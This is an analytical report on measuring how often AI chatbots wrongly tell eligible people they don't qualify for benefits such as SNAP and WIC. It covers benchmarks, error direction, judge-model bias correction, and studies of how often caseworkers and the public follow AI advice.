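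*Reducing Time Taxes and Administrative Burdens*, a White House post (Berger, 2023), cites another total, "as much as $140 billion according to one estimate", which includes tax credits and health coverage. Nava PBC used the same figure in a grant announcement. The Rockefeller Foundation cites a rough estimate of more than $60 billion from the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust. These totals cover different programs and years, so the spread between them isn't a margin of error.

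Multiplying one of these totals by a chatbot's error rate would give a meaningless figure, because the totals describe money that people already go without, including people who have never asked an assistant anything. The 2022 gap doesn't include people who would have claimed if a chatbot hadn't put them off.

### Why people don't claim

Researchers usually explain not claiming by lack of information, the effort of applying and shame. DWP's *Background information and methodology 2019 to 2020* also lists the size of the benefit. This fits SNAP well, where Vigil and Rahimi estimate that only 34% of people eligible for the minimum benefit or less take part. Not applying may be a sensible choice for many of the rest, as it was for the person with a 30% chance of $25 a month.

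People's reasons for not claiming overlap, and a take-up rate doesn't distinguish between them. Castell and colleagues suspect that effort matters more than information, because in their French experiments, meetings with social workers raised take-up while an online eligibility calculator had no clear effect. Giannarelli told the Center Square that some people know a program exists but assume it is for people much worse off than they are.

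Wang and Ahn (2025), in *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup*, try to separate people who never think about a benefit from those who consider it and decide against it. They followed 2,991 households eligible for WIC month by month, using a long-running US survey. In their model, a household takes part only if it pays attention to the program and then decides that taking part is worthwhile:

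P(takes part) = P(pays attention) × P(decides to take part, if paying attention).

Participation records alone show only the product of two probabilities: that a household is paying attention, and that it chooses to take part if it is. To separate them, Wang and Ahn assume that households already on WIC are paying attention because they use it all the time, so any that leave must have chosen to. These households also have to prove their eligibility again from time to time, and comparing those months with ordinary ones shows how much the paperwork puts people off. The remaining difference between joining and staying reflects attention.

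Households on WIC stayed on it into the next month 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when they had to prove their eligibility again, but only 4.0% of eligible households not on WIC joined in a given month. If eligible households that thought about joining did so as often as participants facing the paperwork stayed, then only about 4% (4.0/94.4) of those outside the program would be paying attention in any month. This calculation is too simple because households outside the program may value it less, and Wang and Ahn's full model allows for such differences. Their main estimates also stayed stable when they relaxed the assumption that participants pay full attention in the months with paperwork.

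The study then compared two kinds of WIC message that Vermont tried in 2016 and 2017. Messages to current participants about the benefits of staying raised the share who stayed by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Reminders to families who had recently left had little effect on that share. In simulations, 77% of the gain in take-up from the messages to current participants came indirectly, because families who stayed on WIC kept paying attention to it. The reminders still did more good per dollar of public money, because the people they brought back valued WIC more.

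The attention effect makes a wrong answer at renewal time especially harmful. If a chatbot persuades a family on WIC that they no longer qualify, the family joins the group with a 4.0% monthly chance of starting. At that rate the average wait is 25 months, a long time in a program that ends at a child's fifth birthday. The real wait would vary a lot, and a family that has just left is probably more likely to return than one that has never heard of WIC.

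The model has no separate category for false beliefs about eligibility, which is a gap when studying AI advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about WIC is paying attention, so if a false "no" stops them from applying, their decision would probably be classified in the model as an active choice. An evaluator who takes "active choice" to mean the person didn't want the benefit would then miss the chatbot's error.

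### Why a national rate can't isolate an assistant's effect

USDA's estimate that 88% of eligible people received SNAP cannot show whether AI assistants put people off claiming, because it covers a year that ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even a current estimate would be too imprecise. Vigil and Rahimi give a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, or about 570,000 people, which accounts only for sampling error. Suppose 2 million eligible people ask an assistant about SNAP in a year and it wrongly puts off 5% of them. At around $200 a month for six months, those 100,000 people would lose about $120 million in total, but take-up would fall by only about a quarter of a point, which is too small a change to detect.

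A change that small would also go unnoticed amid the fall in SNAP participation since the 2025 law. FRAC now puts that fall at about 5.2 million people and notes that USDA revised the figures for many past months downward in September 2026. Before that revision, USDA's Food and Nutrition Service counted 42.1 million recipients in fiscal 2025, with an average benefit of $188 a month. That is 5 million more than Vals AI's figure, and the revision may explain some of the gap.

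A change in the law can lower take-up even if every recipient who is still eligible keeps claiming. Suppose 80 of 100 eligible people receive a benefit, and a new law makes 20 of those 80 ineligible. There are now 60 recipients among 80 eligible people, so take-up has fallen from 80% to 75%. If a chatbot launched that month, people might wrongly blame it for the fall.

Better data would remove some of these problems, but a national rate would still combine the people an assistant helped with those it harmed. If an assistant puts off 100,000 people who would have claimed and prompts 100,000 others to claim, the take-up rate stays the same even though the first group has lost money. Finding the people in that group requires estimating what each person would have done without the assistant's answer.

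## Testing answers against cases with a known entitlement

Before estimating what people would have done without an assistant's answer, an evaluator needs to know how often the answer is wrong. Chat logs are a poor source for this because few people mention their income, savings, rent and household in one conversation, and without those facts nobody can tell whether a "no" was right. The evaluator can avoid this problem by inventing clients. If an invented client lives in California, has $10,000 saved and has had no income for two months, the evaluator can work out from the rules what the client can claim before asking the assistant.

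The procedure has five steps:

1. Write cases, each with the facts about a household and a question that someone in it might ask.
2. Fix the reference answer for each case, which is the answer that experts or an exact calculation say is right.
3. Put the question to the assistant. A person or a second AI model plays the client, so that the assistant can ask for missing facts.
4. Grade the conversation against the reference answer. Experts can do this, or a judge model, an AI model that checks answers against a list of criteria.
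5. Report false "no" and false "yes" answers separately, for each benefit.

Public Benefits Bench, the SNAP test from Vals AI, stops after step four, and so does the main British test.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two models each answer questions from 200 invented people, half of whom are eligible for SNAP.

| | Model A: "yes" | Model A: "no" | Model B: "yes" | Model B: "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
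| 100 eligible people | 70 | 30 | 98 | 2 |
| 100 ineligible people | 2 | 98 | 30 | 70 |

Both models are right 168 times out of 200, so a league table would show 84% for each. But Model A wrongly turns away 30 of the 100 eligible people, and Model B only two. The rates to publish are

false "no" rate = eligible people who get a "no" ÷ all eligible people

false "yes" rate = ineligible people who get a "yes" ÷ all ineligible people.

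Model A gives a false "no" to 30% of eligible people and a false "yes" to 2% of ineligible people. For Model B, the rates are 2% and 30%. Using the earlier SNAP figures of $1,926 for nine months of benefits and $100 for the trouble of applying, a false "no" costs an eligible person $1,826 and a false "yes" costs an ineligible person $100. If 100 eligible and 100 ineligible people all followed the advice, Model A's errors would cost them $54,980 in total and Model B's would cost them $6,652.

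Accuracy is even less informative when few of the test cases involve an eligible household. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, built a test called BeNYfits from 82 New York City programs, including tax credits, child care and a subsidy for air conditioners. One of its two sets of cases imitates the city's population. Each case in that set pairs a household with a program, and the household is eligible in only 15.5% of cases. An assistant that always answered "no" would be right 84.5% of the time.

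| System | Accuracy | Share of eligible pairs it found |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to everyone | 84.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning aloud before each step | 71.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with ProADA | 82.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o with ProADA | 86.8% | 66.7% |

In ProADA, the researchers' own method, a model turns the eligibility rules into computer code, then asks the client for whichever fact the code needs next. With Llama, ProADA found more than half of the eligible pairs but was less accurate than answering "no" every time. These models are well out of date, but one of their mistakes is worth checking for in newer ones. Without ProADA, they often asked only about the person typing, although one eligible family member was enough to qualify the household.

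A change that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions, including an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and all seven errors were false "no" answers. A new prompt telling the model to consider each exemption independently cut the false "no" answers to four but added 20 false "yes" answers, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

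Judged on accuracy alone, the new prompt is the worse choice. But if these had been SNAP cases, it would have left clients better off, with errors costing them $9,304 instead of $12,782. Adding the $150 of agency workload per application from the earlier example makes the total costs of the two prompts almost equal. Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which makes a rules engine meant to replace AI models at this task, so they have an interest in finding such errors. Even so, other testers should publish the same breakdown of errors by direction.

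### An audit of Pennsylvania's eligibility calculator

*Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) is the most thorough example of the whole procedure, though it predates ChatGPT. It tested "Do I Qualify?", a state web page that asked about a household and predicted whether it could get each of five benefits. The researchers took 68,983 Pennsylvania households from a 2017 census survey and estimated the few missing facts from other data. A script entered each household's details into the page, which took about 11.5 seconds on average. To produce the reference answers, a researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned hundreds of pages of rules into code.

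| Benefit | Households eligible according to the calculator | Households eligible under the coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Child care subsidy | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| SNAP | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |

The calculator answered "no" for every household that needed help with child care. Even on the strictest reading of the rules, 3,198 of these households were eligible, so its false "no" rate was 100%, even though its accuracy was 95.4%.

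For school meals, the calculator mostly erred in the opposite direction. It wrongly accepted 939 households, including a family of five with an income of $828,500 (the limit was $55,815), and missed only 19 eligible ones. Combining the results for the benefits would have made the child care result look much less serious, which is why step five is to report each benefit separately.

The SNAP row shows how to handle an uncertain reference answer. The calculator had no questions about child support payments and some other expenses that SNAP deducts from income, so nobody could say exactly who was eligible. Escher and Banovic coded the rules twice, once too strictly and once too generously. Judged against these two versions, the calculator missed between 497 and 5,874 eligible households, or 2% to 22% of all eligible households.

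Some of the SNAP errors occurred because the calculator counted the wages of a schoolchild living with a parent, which the rules ignore. One test family had parents earning $39,000 and a 16-year-old son earning $5,000. Only the parents' earnings counted towards the $41,200 limit, so the family qualified, but the calculator rejected them. When a researcher entered the same family with the son's wages at zero, it accepted them.

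### Choosing the cases

An evaluator could test a chatbot on the same households, but probably not on all of them. Vals AI lists a cost of $3.95 per test for Claude Opus 5. At that price, testing all 68,983 households would cost about $272,000.

With a smaller budget, the evaluator has to choose between finding as many kinds of error as possible and estimating how common errors are. Toles and colleagues made a separate set of cases for each purpose. To find errors, they generated 10,000 random households and picked 56 that together covered every route through the eligibility code that the full 10,000 took. That set is full of rare situations, so its error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the public. The set that imitates New York's population is better for estimating that rate, but it has only 25 households and fewer than 40 eligible pairs. With a different draw of households,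 ProADA's 66.7% could easily have been 52% or 80%.

Only eligible cases measure the false "no" rate, so a test needs plenty of them. If an assistant makes no such error in 100 independent eligible cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. An evaluator can include a higher proportion of eligible people than the population has if the report gives the false "no" and false "yes" rates separately instead of a combined accuracy.

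The source of the cases also affects which topics a test covers. *SNAP_scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, provides 500 questions written for a study of how chatbots affect human accuracy. The researchers generated more than 3,400 questions in proportion to the errors found in SNAP's national quality reviews, and quality control auditors chose the realistic ones. At least two auditors reviewed every answer. The researchers also held back another 270 questions in case models have already trained on the public ones. The national reviews check the benefit amounts of households already on SNAP, so the mix of topics reflects payment errors and may miss many of the reasons people never apply.

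Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. The Pennsylvania family is one example, and Propel's savings question for Texas and California is another. OpenAI's o3 Mini passed the Texas question and failed the California one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse. Each scored one out of two, but a false "no" in California could deprive someone of months of food benefits, while a false "yes" in Texas leads to a wasted application. An evaluator who had tested only the Texas question would have picked o3 Mini, the wrong model for Californians.

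### Fixing the reference answers

Even a simple number, such as a state's income limit for Medicaid, can have more than one correct value. Each state sets its own limit as a percentage of the federal poverty line, and some published tables add five points because the rules disregard that much income. An assistant's answer could therefore differ from the answer key by five points and still be right. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) avoided this problem by writing the exact definition and date into each question. The study covered three limits in every state and Washington, DC, and asked two models each of the 153 questions twice.

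Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct limit for pregnant women and infants 48% to 68% of the time, but for parents only 21% to 28% of the time. They had no web search and little or no time to reason, so an ordinary chatbot may do better. Some wrong answers were real limits from other states. For Louisiana's pregnancy limit, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 259%, which is Maryland's figure without the extra five points.

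The number of those mix-ups depends heavily on which figures the answer key includes. Claude initially appeared to repeat another state's figure on 37 questions, and GPT on 47. Feng then removed answers that also matched the right state's figures from earlier years, or its figures with the five points handled differently, and the counts fell to 10 and 25. For example, Claude answered 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

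The study doesn't split the errors by direction, though its data would allow it. An income limit that is too low discourages everyone whose income falls between it and the correct limit, while one that is too high encourages people to apply in vain.

Official sources can also be wrong or incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared AI legal research tools with a report from the US Department of Labor. One tool, STARA, appeared to make errors by citing laws that the report didn't list, but some of those laws were real and the report had omitted them. Pennsylvania's state manual still described a cash benefit that had ended in August 2019. An answer key that omits an exception marks a correct "yes" as false encouragement and a false "no" as correct. Experts should therefore review the assistant's apparent errors, and a sample of its apparent successes, before anyone publishes the results.

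AI can help write the coded rules, but it needs human supervision. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes how Georgetown University researchers tried this with SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states. The models they used in 2024 did better when the policy logic was simple and the prompts were detailed, and complex rules still needed a person to check the code. Checking matters even more when the code serves as an answer key, because if the model that wrote it makes the same mistake as the model under test, the test will count that mistake as a correct answer.

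### What Public Benefits Bench measures

The 459 questions in Public Benefits Bench cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and published scores use a random 230 of them. GPT-5.5 plays the client and Claude Opus 4.7 is the judge model. On average, twelve models met these shares of the experts' criteria:

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
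| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. Both could search the web and ask follow-up questions. Claude Opus 5 worked for about 30 minutes on each question, so its score may not reflect what somebody gets from a quick chat on a phone.

Conversation seems to help far more than web search, but the simulated client's questions may explain part of the gain. In the sample about unspent benefits in Missouri, the notes that Vals AI gave the client include points that a good answer should cover, such as the notice period before benefits expire. The assistant mentioned the notice before the client asked about it, but in other conversations the client's questions could lead the assistant to cover points it would have missed. The notes should describe only the client's circumstances and leave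 out what a good answer should cover.

The size of the gain also changed between versions of the test. In the archived June 2026 version, Vals AI reported that conversation without web search added about 7.6 points. In the current version, the gain for the same twelve models is 24.5 points, mainly because their average score for a single reply fell from 41.1% to 28.2%. The judge model's reported accuracy is identical in both versions, and Vals AI gives no reason for the change alongside the new scores. Until it does, it is safer to conclude that conversation helps than to rely on a specific figure for the gain.

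The score is the share of criteria that answers meet, and an answer can miss two criteria out of seven without containing a false statement. Vals AI therefore misread its top score of 71.7% when it wrote in June that people "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time".

Most criteria seem to list what an answer should include. For the Missouri question, they appear to include a warning not to build up a large balance because it could be stolen. An answer without the warning would fail that criterion, but nobody would lose an entitlement as a result. A low score therefore probably measures omission more than discouragement, and some omissions are trivial. A worse problem is that an answer could wrongly tell someone they don't qualify, meet five other criteria about documents and deadlines, and still get a respectable score.

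Vals AI doesn't publish the direction of the errors, so nobody outside the company can work out a false "no" rate from the 76.9%. The company has the transcripts and the experts' criteria, so it could mark each failed criterion as a false "no", a false "yes", an important omission or a minor one. It already hopes to classify its questions by what is at stake.

### Correcting for the judge model's mistakes

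The judge model makes mistakes of its own. To measure them, Vals AI compared its grades with those of SNAP experts on 20 answers.

| | Judge model passed it | Judge model failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts passed it | 67 | 15 |
| Experts failed it | 7 | 33 |

The judge recognized 67 of the 82 criteria that the answers really met, or 81.7%. It also passed 7 of the 40 that they didn't meet, or 17.5%. If *t* is the true score, *a* is 81.7% and *b* is 17.5%, the published score *q* should be

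*q* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*.

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For Claude Opus 5 it gives (76.9 − 17.5)/(81.7 − 17.5), or about 93%.

| | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Average, single reply | 28.2% | 17% |
| Average, web search only | 32.7% | 24% |
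| Average, conversation only | 52.7% | 55% |
| Average, both | 58.4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5, both | 76.9% | 93% |

Correcting for the judge's errors raises scores above about 49% and lowers scores below it, because those errors move every model's score towards the middle. The best models may therefore be better than measured, and a single reply from an average model may be even worse.

The 93% is too uncertain to quote as a finding. A rough 95% margin of error runs from 80% to 100%, and even that is too narrow because it treats the criteria as independent when they come from only 20 answers. If the judge had correctly passed four more of them, the corrected score would have been 86%.

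Vals AI also chose its judge using answers from a different model, GPT-5.5 without web search. The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate when it grades Claude Opus 5 with web search, whose answers may be longer or clearer. If the judge recognized 90% of Claude Opus 5's correct points, the corrected score would be 82%.

The four counts also add up to only 122, although Vals AI refers to 124 graded criteria. The same two are missing for all three other models it considered as judges. Vals AI seems to have counted them as disagreements, since the published accuracy of 80.6% is 100 out of 124. The corrected score would be between 92% and 95%, depending on which kind of disagreement they were, so this discrepancy matters much less than the other problems.

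For a single important model, it would be better to have experts grade its own answers. If they graded 122 criteria and passed 93%, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, compared with about 13 for the corrected score. But this takes new expert time for every model, which is presumably why Vals AI uses a judge for the 50 models on its leaderboard.

A judge that looks for discouragement errors needs its own correction, because such errors may be rare. If 5% of answers contain one, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of harmless answers, it will flag 14% of all answers. That is nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. Experts should check every flagged answer if they can, plus a random sample of the unflagged answers to find out what the judge missed.

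### A false "no" inside a high score

The largest of these tests is CitizenQuery-UK, which has 22,066 questions about British public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write the questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the UK government's website. Three people checked a sample of 100. Some of the question-and-answer pairs are odd. According to one reference answer in the paper, an employer's tax refund normally arrives within three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days", and the employer asking is supposedly under 18.

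For grading, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each answer into separate claims and checks whether the reference answer supports them. Precision is the share of claims that it supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The average scores of the 11 models ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when they were given no example answers. None of the models declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time.

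That formula can give a high score to an answer containing a false "no". Suppose the reference answer has eight facts, and an assistant makes 15 claims, 14 of them correct and the other "you are not eligible". Precision is 14/15, recall is 1 and the score is 0.97, which is higher than the median score of every model in the study. The score can also stay high when an answer omits a fact, because the formula counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Several claims about how to apply can make up for a missing exception.

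In an example from the Open Data Institute, where the project's lead researcher works, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave false eligibility rules for Guardian's Allowance, a British benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. The answer restricted the benefit to guardians of a child who has died and excluded people who get other benefits for the child. The first condition is so strange that a reader might doubt it. The second is also false but sounds reasonable, and many people raising an orphaned child probably do get another benefit for the child.

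The institute's other examples err in different directions. Llama 3.1 8B said a father's name could be added to a birth certificate only with a court order, which overstates the requirement. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Majithia and colleagues don't score errors by direction, so both count as unsupported claims.

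The researchers point out that Llama 3.1 8B graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so it may have favored its own answers. The same concern applies to Public Benefits Bench, where Claude Opus 4.7 graded the Claude models that top the leaderboard.

### Repeating the test

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one run per case isn't enough. When questions were asked twice in Feng's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure both times for 93% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for only 77%. If an assistant wrongly turns away an eligible client in three runs out of ten, the evaluator should record a 30% error rate for that case rather than a pass or a fail. Evaluators need a separate test to measure how the answer changes with the wording of the question or with who seems to be asking.

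Models also change over time, mostly for the better. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes putting the savings question to 44 models in August and September 2025, this time without naming a state. Older models such as GPT-3.5 answered that $10,000 might make the person ineligible. Newer ones such as GPT-5 explained that it depended on the state, and that 37 states and Washington, DC, had dropped the limit for most applicants. Some added that Nebraska's limit was $25,000, so the person could qualify there too. The typical answer went from discouraging to useful in about 18 months. This is a single question, but people often ask it before deciding whether to apply.

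A model's accuracy can also change while its name stays the same. Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got 10% of the spacecraft cases wrong in March 2026 and 1.5% in April. Accuracy could fall in the same way. Evaluators should publish the date and settings of each run, and agencies that rely on a score should repeat the test regularly.

The reference answers need dates for the same reason. If Texas dropped its savings limit, "no" would become the wrong answer for the Texan with $10,000. An assistant that had learned the old rule would tell eligible people they don't qualify, and an evaluator using an outdated answer key would mark those answers correct.

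## Checking what happens when a person acts on the answer

If an assistant wrongly tells an eligible person that they don't qualify, they may lose months of benefits if they believe it, but they lose nothing if they apply anyway. Testing the assistant on invented clients can't show how often each happens, because no real person reads the answers. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how often people do what the assistant tells them. The evaluator also needs to check what happens when the advice is accurate, because the agency may still refuse someone who follows it after an earlier refusal.

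### A trial with 125 caseworkers

The closest evidence on benefits comes from caseworkers, who help clients claim but don't decide the claims. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

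The suggestions were correct and incorrect answers that the researchers had collected beforehand from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and that SNAP experts had reviewed. The researchers could set the share of correct suggestions anywhere from 53% to 100% because they didn't use a live chatbot. The results therefore remain useful even though the models are now old.

| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy |
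|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised caseworkers' average accuracy, but the average doesn't show how much harm wrong suggestions did. The researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion for 35 of the questions. Caseworkers got 38% of these right on their own, 73% after a correct suggestion and about 19% after a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from roughly 75% to 25%. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

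On those easy questions, a correct suggestion could add at most 25 points, while a wrong one took away about 50. A chatbot would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time to avoid making caseworkers worse at questions they could already answer. Across all 35 questions, being right 36% of the time would be enough, because correct suggestions helped so much on the hard ones.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived in the suggestions and the actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. Across the 35 questions, they followed correct and wrong suggestions at about the same rate. Out of every 100 answers, 62 would have been wrong without help, and correct suggestions fixed a net 35 of these (56%). The other 38 would have been right, and wrong suggestions made a net 19 or 20 of these wrong (51%).

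Gosciak and colleagues call the correct suggestions that caseworkers ignored "the much larger problem". Even with perfect suggestions, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. Ignored suggestions may well be the larger problem for average accuracy, since most suggestions from a good chatbot are correct. They matter less for measuring discouragement, because a client whose caseworker ignores a correct suggestion is no worse off than without the chatbot, while a client whose caseworker follows a wrong one may lose a benefit they would otherwise have received.

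### Working out how often people follow a false "no"

The drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often caseworkers follow a false "no". Some caseworkers would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, and many of the wrong suggestions were something other than "you don't qualify". For example, one question is whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. A false "no" there would reduce the client's benefit but wouldn't stop the claim.

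An evaluator with the individual answers can calculate the rate in three steps:

1. Keep only the questions where the client qualifies and the suggestion says they don't.
2. Find *s*, the share of caseworkers who answer "no" after seeing that suggestion, and *n*, the share who answer "no" without any suggestion.
3. Calculate the following rate, (*s* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

The denominator leaves out people who would have said "no" anyway. The formula assumes that seeing a false "no" would not make any of them change their answer.

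One of the study's sample questions is about a full-time student who is caring for a 3-year-old and can get SNAP because of an exemption for people caring for young children. Suppose 25 of 100 caseworkers say that full-time students are ineligible when working alone, and 65 say so after the chatbot suggests it. The rate of following the chatbot is then (65 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 53%.

If the chatbot makes this mistake for 10% of eligible clients, it causes 4% of all eligible clients to get a false "no" (10% of the 40-point difference). Multiplying 10% by 53% gives 5.3%, which is too high because it includes clients whom the caseworker would have misinformed anyway.

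The Los Angeles researchers released their data, so someone could do this calculation for the real trial. They would first have to mark which wrong suggestions were false "no" answers, since the published results don't separate them. The number of caseworkers in each group implies 583 answers given after a wrong suggestion, or about 17 per question. If a third of those suggestions were false "no" answers, the data would be enough to estimate a rough overall rate but not a rate for each question.

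### Would claimants behave like caseworkers?

The researchers chose caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop wrong answers from reaching clients, but the results suggest that caseworkers would often pass them on. Claimants might follow wrong answers even more often, because they usually know less about the rules than the caseworkers in the trial, who had an average of four years' experience.

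But parts of the trial probably made participants more likely to follow the suggestions than they would be at work. The clients were invented, so a mistake harmed nobody, whereas a claimant with several months of food benefits at stake has more reason to check. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, although about 63% of them normally used Google at least once a day. They also picked the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question.

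A false "no" is also easier to follow than most advice, because the claimant only has to do nothing, whereas following a "yes" means filling in a form and attending an interview. Studies that measure how often people act on advice could therefore underestimate how often they would give up on a benefit after a false "no".

### How often the public follows AI advice

None of the available studies of the general public tested benefits advice, and their results vary a lot. The highest figure comes from a UK AI Security Institute experiment with 2,302 people in Britain, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did more than 60% of those whose advice a model had rated as high-stakes.

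The 75.6% of people who said they followed the chatbot's advice may have exaggerated how much of it they followed, and the advice was rarely bad, so this figure doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice. In a comparison group that talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so some people seem to report following whatever a chatbot suggests.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the early conversations. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after every conversation, people learned to distrust this chatbot, and it persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it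 persuaded them 48% of the time, while a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time.

Claimants are much more like the group without feedback. Someone who acts on a false "yes" eventually gets a refusal letter and may trust the assistant less next time, but someone who accepts a false "no" gets no such correction. The 48% may still be too high for benefits advice, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for its answer, and an ordinary assistant doesn't usually try to persuade people that they are ineligible.

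A wrong answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but hardly any did when they had access to the AI. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. This is worrying for benefits because someone who isn't sure whether they qualify has a reason to call the office or apply and see. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made participants follow the AI less, so a claimant with money at stake might be more careful.

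Two experiments found much less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, yet donations were about the same in all three groups. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment with 400 people. Participants who started one unit further from the AI's recommendation ended up about 0.93 units further from it, so most of the original gap remained.

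Decisions about donations and pensions depend partly on what a person wants, and people may already have made up their minds. Whether someone qualifies for SNAP is a factual question, which they ask because they don't know the answer. The caseworker trial and the experiment with wrong answers are therefore probably better guides, and both point to a rate near 50%. That rate is still a guess for benefits, so until someone measures it, an evaluator could try 25%, 50% and 75% and publish all three results. If an assistant gives 30 out of 100 eligible people a false "no", and all 30 would otherwise have applied, these rates imply that it puts off between 7 and 23 of them.

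### Does checking protect people?

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did. But the 947 could include someone who checks one answer in 20, so the survey doesn't show what share of answers people check. One person the researchers interviewed said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush.

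*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a review that separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often mix up. Someone may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells the Californian with $10,000 that their savings are too high. If they then check a page that lists only the federal savings limit, it will seem to confirm the mistake.

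*The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at people searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more did worse, and those who understood more about chatbots did better. Opening more web pages outside the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether they got the answer right. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count a visit to another page as protection, though this result doesn't prove that checking is useless, since people may check more when a question is hard.

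General warnings don't seem to help much either. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" help, and more promising results from telling people where a system tends to fail. On a benefits site, "savings limits differ by state, so check yours" would probably work better than a general disclaimer, though this needs testing.

An evaluator could show members of the public an answer that wrongly says an invented household doesn't qualify, then let them search freely. The evaluator would record whether they doubted the answer, what they looked up, whether they found the right rule and whether they would still apply. A comparison group that isn't shown an answer would show how many people would give up without seeing the false one.

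### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

People also ask assistants why an agency refused them and what to do next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing. The rules exclude families that have more than $100,000 in net assets or own a home they could live in, and this family is excluded on both grounds.

Google's Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application. It correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but it left out the home. If the family brings its assets below $100,000 and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home. This omission error results in false encouragement, since it leads the family to make a second claim that can't succeed.

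Arunkumar V calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has recourse validity if changing the facts it cites could reverse the refusal without changing what the person is applying for. For example, if a college refuses a student a grant, switching to a different grant doesn't count.

A reason here means a set of facts just large enough to cause a refusal by itself. To show a person how to get approved, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason, because any reason it misses will still cause a refusal after the cited facts change. If it cites one from each, some change to those facts will get the person approved. A single reason is therefore enough only if it shares a changeable fact with every other reason.

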